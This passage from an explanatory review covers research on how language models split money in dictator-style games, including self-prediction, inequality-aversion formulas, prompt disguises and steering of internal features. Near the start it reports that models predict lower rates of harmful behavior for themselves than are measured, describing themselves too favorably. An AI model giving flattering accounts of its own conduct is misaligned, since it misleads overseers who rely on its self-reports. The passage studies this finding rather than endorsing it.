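| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

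The models predicted their own choices no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' predictions about themselves were a better guide to a model's choices than its own predictions were. Most likely, a model has learned roughly how AI assistants behave and describes that instead of drawing on knowledge of its own tendencies. The most capable models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at predicting their own choices than the smaller ones.

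The study also provides some support for Andric's suspicion. Given only a general description, models predicted rates of harmful behavior that averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. Their predictions about themselves were about 15 points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this second comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs to be replicated. But unlike the calibration gap, it compares one rate with another, and it shows models describing themselves too favorably.

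Models might not also overstate their gifts, since giving less than half isn't clearly harmful and they may have less reason to deny it. A model might also overestimate everyone's generosity, not just its own. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 predict what people did in six dictator games that differed only in the verb describing the choice, such as "give", "donate" or "steal". The share of people who chose altruistically ranged from 5% to 29% across the games. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would make people more altruistic, but its estimates were significantly too high overall. A self-prediction test should therefore also ask the model what people and other AI models would give, since overestimating everyone's gifts by $10 would not show a bias toward itself.

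### When models describe themselves correctly

Training can improve self-prediction. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character or whether the answer would favor wealth. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

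Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the behavior of a version of Llama 3 70B that had learned to predict itself. Llama still predicted its own answers 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did, although both had trained on the same kind of examples and GPT-4o was generally more capable. This suggests that Llama was using some information about itself that GPT-4o didn't learn from Llama's behavior alone. The advantage was limited to simple tasks, and the models had trouble predicting features of longer answers, such as stories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) likewise reports that models are poor at predicting their own responses.

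Models can also describe tendencies that researchers have trained into them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes two examples. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to lotteries. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

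These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar. A tendency that researchers deliberately train into a model is usually strong and consistent, so the model has a simple fact to report. How often a model gives in to a user, or how much it shares in a dictator game, depends on the situation and is the combined result of many separate answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single step of the model's computation represents such a rate, which would make it hard to report.

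Training a model on records of its own behavior doesn't fully solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, the models got better at predicting the behavior covered by the training, but the training also changed that behavior, so the models were partly describing how they used to act. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behavior.

The dictator game could test both possibilities directly. A researcher could train one copy of a model to give about $20 of every $100 and another to give about $60, using only examples of choices that never mention generosity. If each copy then predicted its own gift correctly in new versions of the game, and did so better than the other copy could, this would show that a model can have accurate information about how much it gives. The original model, which nobody trained to give a particular amount, might still predict a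 gift of $50 by default.

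## Is there a stable preference behind the allocations?

A model with a stable preference would show the same attitude to money and equality however researchers described the game, but the models tested so far mostly do not. Many of the ten models that Cook and colleagues studied split money as if they disliked inequality, but several changed their offers sharply when the same game was presented as a rent negotiation or a currency sale. Experiments on models' internal activity give better evidence of something general behind the allocations. In one small model, a change to this activity that raises giving in the dictator game also shifts choices in several other games.

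### A formula for disliking inequality

Cook and colleagues start from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If a player gives away a share p of the money, the result is worth

v(p) = (1 − p) − a × max(1 − 2p, 0) − b × max(2p − 1, 0)

to her. The first term is the share she keeps. The second applies when she keeps more than half, in which case 1 − 2p is the gap between the two shares and a measures how much she dislikes being ahead. The third applies when she gives away more than half, and b measures how much she dislikes being behind.

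If she is ahead and gives away one more percentage point, she loses a point but the gap shrinks by two, so the gift is worth making if 2a is greater than 1. If a is above 0.5, she should therefore keep giving until the split is equal and then stop, because any further gift costs her money and also puts her behind. If a is below 0.5, she should keep everything. In symbols, v(p) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p for p up to one half, which is a straight line that rises when a is above 0.5 and falls when it is below.

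Cook and colleagues report the logarithms of their estimates. For Phi 4, log a is 0.394, so a is e^0.394, or about 1.48. For people, they cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi and give log a as −0.86, so a is about 0.42. The table shows what the formula implies for these values.

| Share given | Value with Phi 4's estimates | Value with the human estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.48 | 0.58 |
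| 25% | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | −0.66 | 0.00 |

Phi 4 should split equally, and a person with the average human parameter values should slightly prefer to keep everything. Eight of the nine models with estimates have an *a* above 0.5, ranging from 1.48 for Phi 4 to 3.68 for OLMo 2. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17. Cook and colleagues could not estimate Gemma 3's parameters because it never gave anything. Some estimates are very imprecise. For example, Llama 4 Scout's *a* is 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 14.

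Taken literally, the high values imply that Phi 4 should prefer burning $100 to keeping it all. Keeping the whole pot is worth −0.48 to Phi 4, while burning it is worth zero, because both players get nothing and there is no gap between them. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people would never burn money in this way. Cook and colleagues' models had no way to destroy money, so the data do not test this prediction.

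### Two problems with the human comparison

Fehr and Schmidt used α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead. Cook and colleagues reverse the letters, but they may have copied the human figures without swapping them. In that case, the human figure to compare with Phi 4's 1.48 is 0.49, not 0.42. The conclusion holds either way because both figures are below 0.5. But at 0.49, keeping everything is worth 0.51 and splitting equally is worth 0.50, so the average person would be almost indifferent. The average also describes actual people poorly, since many clearly prefer one option or the other.

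The second problem is that the recipient in Cook and colleagues' game can refuse the offer. Refusal doesn't hurt the model making the offer, and the formula leaves it out, but some models' explanations treat it as a threat. Mistral Small 3.1, playing the accountant, noted that a refusal would leave it with everything, yet it made its offer partly so that "both parties have an incentive to accept".

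Suppose a purely selfish model mistook the game for an ultimatum game and offered 40% to avoid a refusal. Its real a would be zero, but the formula has no term for the risk of refusal, so the fit would put a above 0.5, wrongly implying a dislike of inequality. Removing the refusal step from the prompt would show how much this mistake affects the estimate.

Cook and colleagues checked whether models respond to the rules of the game. In their "pie game", one player divides the pot into two parts and the other chooses which part to take. Even a selfish player should split equally, because the other player will take the larger part. All eight models they tested came fairly close to an equal split, with baseline estimates of 49% to 60%. Most of them could have done so by answering "half" by default, but Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game, so a default can't explain its 49% in this one.

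### Why a good fit proves little

A model's offers vary from run to run, so Cook and colleagues add random noise to the value of each offer. The probability of an offer p becomes

P(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ exp(v(i)/λ)

where the sum runs over every possible offer i, and a larger λ means more noise. They describe the estimated noise as small. For Phi 4, λ is about 0.31. If offers come in steps of 10%, the fitted formula has Phi 4 offering exactly half in only about 42% of runs, 40% in another 22% and 30% in 12%. That leaves a good deal to chance.

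The equation has the same form as the one for sampling a token at a given temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the match is exact when a model answers with a single token. Sampling that token is mathematically the same as adding a particular kind of random noise to each option's utility and picking the option with the highest total, where the utilities are the model's raw scores for the tokens. In this sense, every language model has utilities for any one prompt, however arbitrary its answers. A real preference also requires the scores to stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

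Buchanan and Foster tested for stable preferences using investments rather than gifts. Twelve models chose between assets that differed in average return and risk. They almost always avoided assets that were worse in both respects, and they ranked assets consistently. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, clearly worse asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These changes usually affected the strength of a preference without reversing it, so they matter most when two options are nearly tied. If giving works in the same way, a model whose a is close to 0.5 could switch between giving half and giving nothing because of the layout of the prompt.

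Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality formula is flexible enough to fit essentially any behavior in the dictator game. But it doesn't fit a model that nearly always gives a little over a quarter, as DeepSeek-R1 did in Li and Shirado's experiment. Under the formula, the value of an offer changes at a constant rate between nothing and half, so the most likely offer in that range must be either nothing or half.

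They also argue that the preferences are consistent because the share a model offers hardly depends on the size of the pot. This is weak evidence because the prompt asks for a proportion between 0 and 1, so a model that always writes 0.5 would pass this test without weighing its own payoff against the other player's.

### The same game in other words

A harder test is whether behavior under some descriptions of a game predicts behavior under a new description. Dong and colleagues score this on a scale where 0 means that the prediction carries over perfectly. Choices between lotteries scored 0.052 on average. Dictator-game choices scored 0.525, tied with the trust game for the worst score of the seven games. Changing the description therefore affected how these models shared money much more than how they handled risk.

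The score is a worst-case measure, so it can make a modest change look large. Dong and colleagues also calculated how much adding the wording to the payoffs improved predictions of the models' choices. Averaged over the games, the wording explained an extra 7.6% of the variation in choices when models answered directly, and 3.4% when they reasoned first.

Cook and colleagues changed the story much more, using what they call prompt masking. In one version, a landlord can offer a tenant a lower rent for the next year. If the tenant refuses and leaves, the landlord still gets the full rent at no extra cost. Another version is the sale of leftover yen described earlier. In a third, a currency trader decides what discount to offer an institutional buyer. A selfish player should offer no reduction or discount in any of them.

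In the disguised versions the model gives advice, so the table compares them with the plain game in which the model advises Player A. The figures are estimates for answers without a reason and exclude the effect of the sum. In the landlord version, three of the models suggested somewhat smaller reductions when the rent was higher.

| Model | Plain game | Landlord | Yen for an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
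| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 16.0% | 53.1% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |

No single value of a could produce any of these rows. Phi 4, for example, recommends giving up half in two versions and about a sixth in the third. Gemma 3 became more generous in the landlord version, so disguising the game does not simply reveal an underlying selfishness.

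The plain adviser prompt also includes a reminder, missing from the disguised versions, that Player A wants "the highest possible number of points". This makes the drop for OLMo 2 and Phi 4 more striking, since they recommended half despite the reminder and much less in the landlord version without it. Some of the difference between players and advisers reported earlier may also be due to this reminder rather than the role, because the prompts that made the model a player did not include it.

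The two Llama 4 models recommended no discount in the currency versions. The disguise itself may have had little effect, because Scout had already recommended only about 1% as an adviser in the plain game, compared with the 46% it offered as a player.

### Do models recognize the experiment?

A model that recognizes the dictator game might repeat what it has read about it. Cook and colleagues found references to the research literature in several models' explanations, and they think the disguises worked partly by steering models away from that literature. But the disguises changed other things too. People often split a windfall equally, but it would be odd for a landlord to halve the rent for no reason. Cook and colleagues also chose some of the stories to make the other party more distant or anonymous, which lowers giving in people, and they arrived at the prompts through a lot of trial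 and error. The results can't show how much of the drop comes from models failing to recognize the game.

If models were repeating the literature accurately, they would also be able to predict what people give. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* tested this by giving GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries and asking it to estimate how 1,000 people would choose in each. In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. In the 41 experiments with full data, GPT-4 did correctly predict where human gifts cluster.

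| Gift | Share of people | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 thus predicted that fewer than one person in six would split equally. Chat models often split equally in almost every run, so they can't simply be choosing what they predict people would choose. They might still be repeating a norm ("a fair person gives half") that appears in their training data far more often than tables of results do. The published results of many of the experiments may also have been in GPT-4's training data, but it overestimated giving even in the older studies, which were more likely to be included.

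*BehaviorBench* (2026) includes models newer than GPT-4 and has them predict people's choices in games of several rounds. In the dictator game, the average error was 10.3 for GLM-5.2, 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, apparently in dollars out of $100. These are errors in predicting individual choices, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's 12-percentage-point error in predicting the average.

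Changing the payoffs of a familiar game gives a cleaner test of memory. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with the ultimatum game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. A player who refuses an offer normally gets nothing, but in the altered version she gets 40 points, so she should refuse anything lower. People in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third of the 100 points. Offers between 30 and 40 therefore distinguish a model that repeats the human result from one that calculates the payoffs.

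Bin Tareaf presented twelve open models with a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one, a small model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold where the payoffs required. Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game, where refusing an offer earned 40 points, it started refusing offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. This matches the human threshold in the ordinary game, which no longer makes sense with the altered payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40, which neither recalling human behavior nor calculating the payoffs would explain.

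These results concern players who respond to another player's move, which a dictator doesn't do. In Bin Tareaf's ordinary dictator game, none of the twelve models came within five percentage points of the human average of 28%. Some models may take a number or a norm from memory, but that clearly doesn't make them reproduce the human data.

### Looking inside one small model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the allocations in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared two prompts that differ in one word, "You are a generous decision maker" and "You are a selfish decision maker". The model gave away 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With neither word it gave away 46.4%, close to the generous figure.

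As the model processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Many signals are mixed together in this list, which makes it hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites the list as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f is a number measuring how active that feature is. Zhang and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the list, but only a few are active at once, which is what "sparse" means. Sparsity often gives a feature a recognizable meaning. For instance, one feature in layer 23 makes the model more likely to write "split" or "50", and one in layer 28 makes it more likely to write "zero".

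They then searched for features that separate the generous prompt from the selfish one:

1. They subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one.
2. They measured how far this difference pointed along each feature.
3. They kept only features that ranked highly, and pointed the same way, in the original pair of prompts and all eight reworded pairs.
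4. They took the 2,048 strongest, about 0.024% of all the features in the model.

To test whether these differences affect the answer, Zhang and colleagues next swapped activations. They ran the generous prompt with chosen features set to their values under the selfish prompt, then did the reverse. Giving fell in the first case and rose in the second. Nearly all of the effect came from 655 of the 2,048 features. Swapping one group of 328 of these lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, while swapping the other 327 lowered it by 1.0. Swapping an equally large random group from the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. The 10.3-point drop is more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts, a large effect for so few features.

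The last step, steering, needs no persona. Zhang and colleagues combined the differences in the 655 features into a single pattern g for each layer and added it while the model answered the neutral prompt:

new activity = h + s × g

Steering with a positive strength s moved the gifts towards an equal split, while a negative s moved them towards zero. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

The same pattern, taken only from the dictator game, also changed the model's behavior in other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. Steering it toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering it toward selfishness cut it to 2.8%. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game shifted in the same directions. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms in different games, which could not have been established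 from its answers alone. The results can't be explained by wording in the dictator game that happens to suggest sharing, because the other prompts are worded differently.

### Altruism, equality or the middle

Generous steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as the responder in the ultimatum game, which doesn't look generous. A responder who cared about the other player's money would accept less, while one who cared about equality, or who tended to name numbers near the middle, would demand more. The table lists what each explanation predicts, including for two games in which the recipient gets more or less than the model gives up.

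| Test, with $100 to divide | Altruism | Dislike of inequality | Habit of writing a middle number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest offer accepted | Low | Near $50 | Near $50 |
| Recipient gets four times the gift | Up to $100 | $20 | Near $50 |
| Recipient gets a quarter of the gift | Little or nothing | $80 | Near $50 |

Gifts of $20 and $80 leave both players with the same amount in their respective games. Zhang and colleagues ran both games and report that generous steering raised the gift and selfish steering lowered it. But they show the results only as curves, without averages, and the direction of the change alone doesn't show whether the outcomes became more equal. For example, if the model already gave more than $20 when the recipient got four times the gift, raising the gift made the outcome less equal.

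To rule out a general effect on numbers, Zhang and colleagues steered the model while it answered three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The steering hardly changed the answers, so the pattern probably doesn't raise every number the model writes. This is weaker evidence against a pull towards the middle, because a puzzle has a definite answer and the model may favour that answer too strongly for a small push to change it. A question with no right answer and nobody to share with would be a better check. The paper includes two, in which the model divides $100 between a safe and a risky investment or between today and next year, but it plots the results without interpreting them.

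These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, released in 2024, that answered with only a number. Larger models may distribute the computation differently, and reasoning models can decide on the allocation in the text they write before answering. The search also began with the words "generous" and "selfish", so it found the features that carry out those instructions. The same features also change the neutral answer, which shows that they can affect it but not that they produce the model's usual 46%.

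### Steering in other models

Cook and colleagues found something similar in four other models with a simpler method that didn't need a sparse autoencoder. They took pairs of prompts about the currency trader that called the model either "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent" and computed the difference in internal activity between the two. Adding this difference, called a control vector, to the models' activity in the ordinary dictator game moved the offers of Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 towards nothing or towards half, depending on the vector's direction. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, moved towards an equal split when the vector was applied at extreme strength.

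The vector came from a story about trading but worked in a game about sharing, which also suggests a shared representation. It had much less effect in the trading story, which seems to push models strongly towards self-interest. In some cases the method failed completely. When Cook and colleagues used it to try to change how patient models were in a simulated job search, Phi 4 responded over a wide range, but Gemma 3 did not respond.

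Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) question in *IDEEA* whether a single direction is enough. They argue that the activity associated with a concept falls into several separate regions, and their method chooses a direction for each prompt. They tested it on Llama 3 8B in two-option dictator games and scored how strongly the model's choices showed each of four motives.

| Condition | Dislike of inequality | Concern for total welfare |
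|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One fixed direction per attention head | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Direction chosen for each prompt | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| System prompt that names the motive | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| System prompt that explains how to decide | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Choosing the steering direction for each prompt helped with total welfare but not with inequality, so the evidence for several directions is mixed here. A system prompt that explained how to decide worked better than any steering for every motive except self-interest. Without steering, the model's strongest motive was self-interest, at 0.56, which seems inconsistent with the near-equal splits a closely related model made in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two-option format may explain the difference, since it often doesn't offer an equal split.

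These methods let researchers finely control how much a model gives, which is useful in simulations. They don't alone show that the model has a stable preference, because a model that researchers can push from giving nothing to giving half could have a firm or weak disposition in ordinary use. Researchers would learn more by comparing how hard they have to push under different wordings.

### Is fairness the product of deliberation?

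Zhang and colleagues also compared how active their features were on three sets of questions that call for quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and three that require several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. The 328 features that changed giving the most were those relatively more active on the reasoning questions. Most of the features they labeled as fairness were in this group, while the self-interested ones were spread over both. They suggest that fairness in the model may depend more on deliberation than on automatic response.

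This seems to conflict with Li and Shirado's finding that models give less when they reason first, but the two results measure different things. Llama wrote no reasoning before its number, so "deliberation" here describes the other tasks on which a feature is active, not anything the model did while dividing the money. Features linked to selfish answers were also active on reasoning questions, so more of this activity wouldn't necessarily make a model fairer.

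The labels may also create part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues labeled a feature as fairness if any of the ten words it promoted most appeared on a list that contains "equal" and "fair", but also "half", "middle", "part", "40", "50" and "60". Such words are common in school mathematics. One of their sample questions asks about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fiber "and half that much white fiber". A feature for halving things would be active on that question and would also help the model write "50" in a dictator game, without representing fairness. Repeating the classification with the numbers and fractions removed from the list would show how many fairness features remain.
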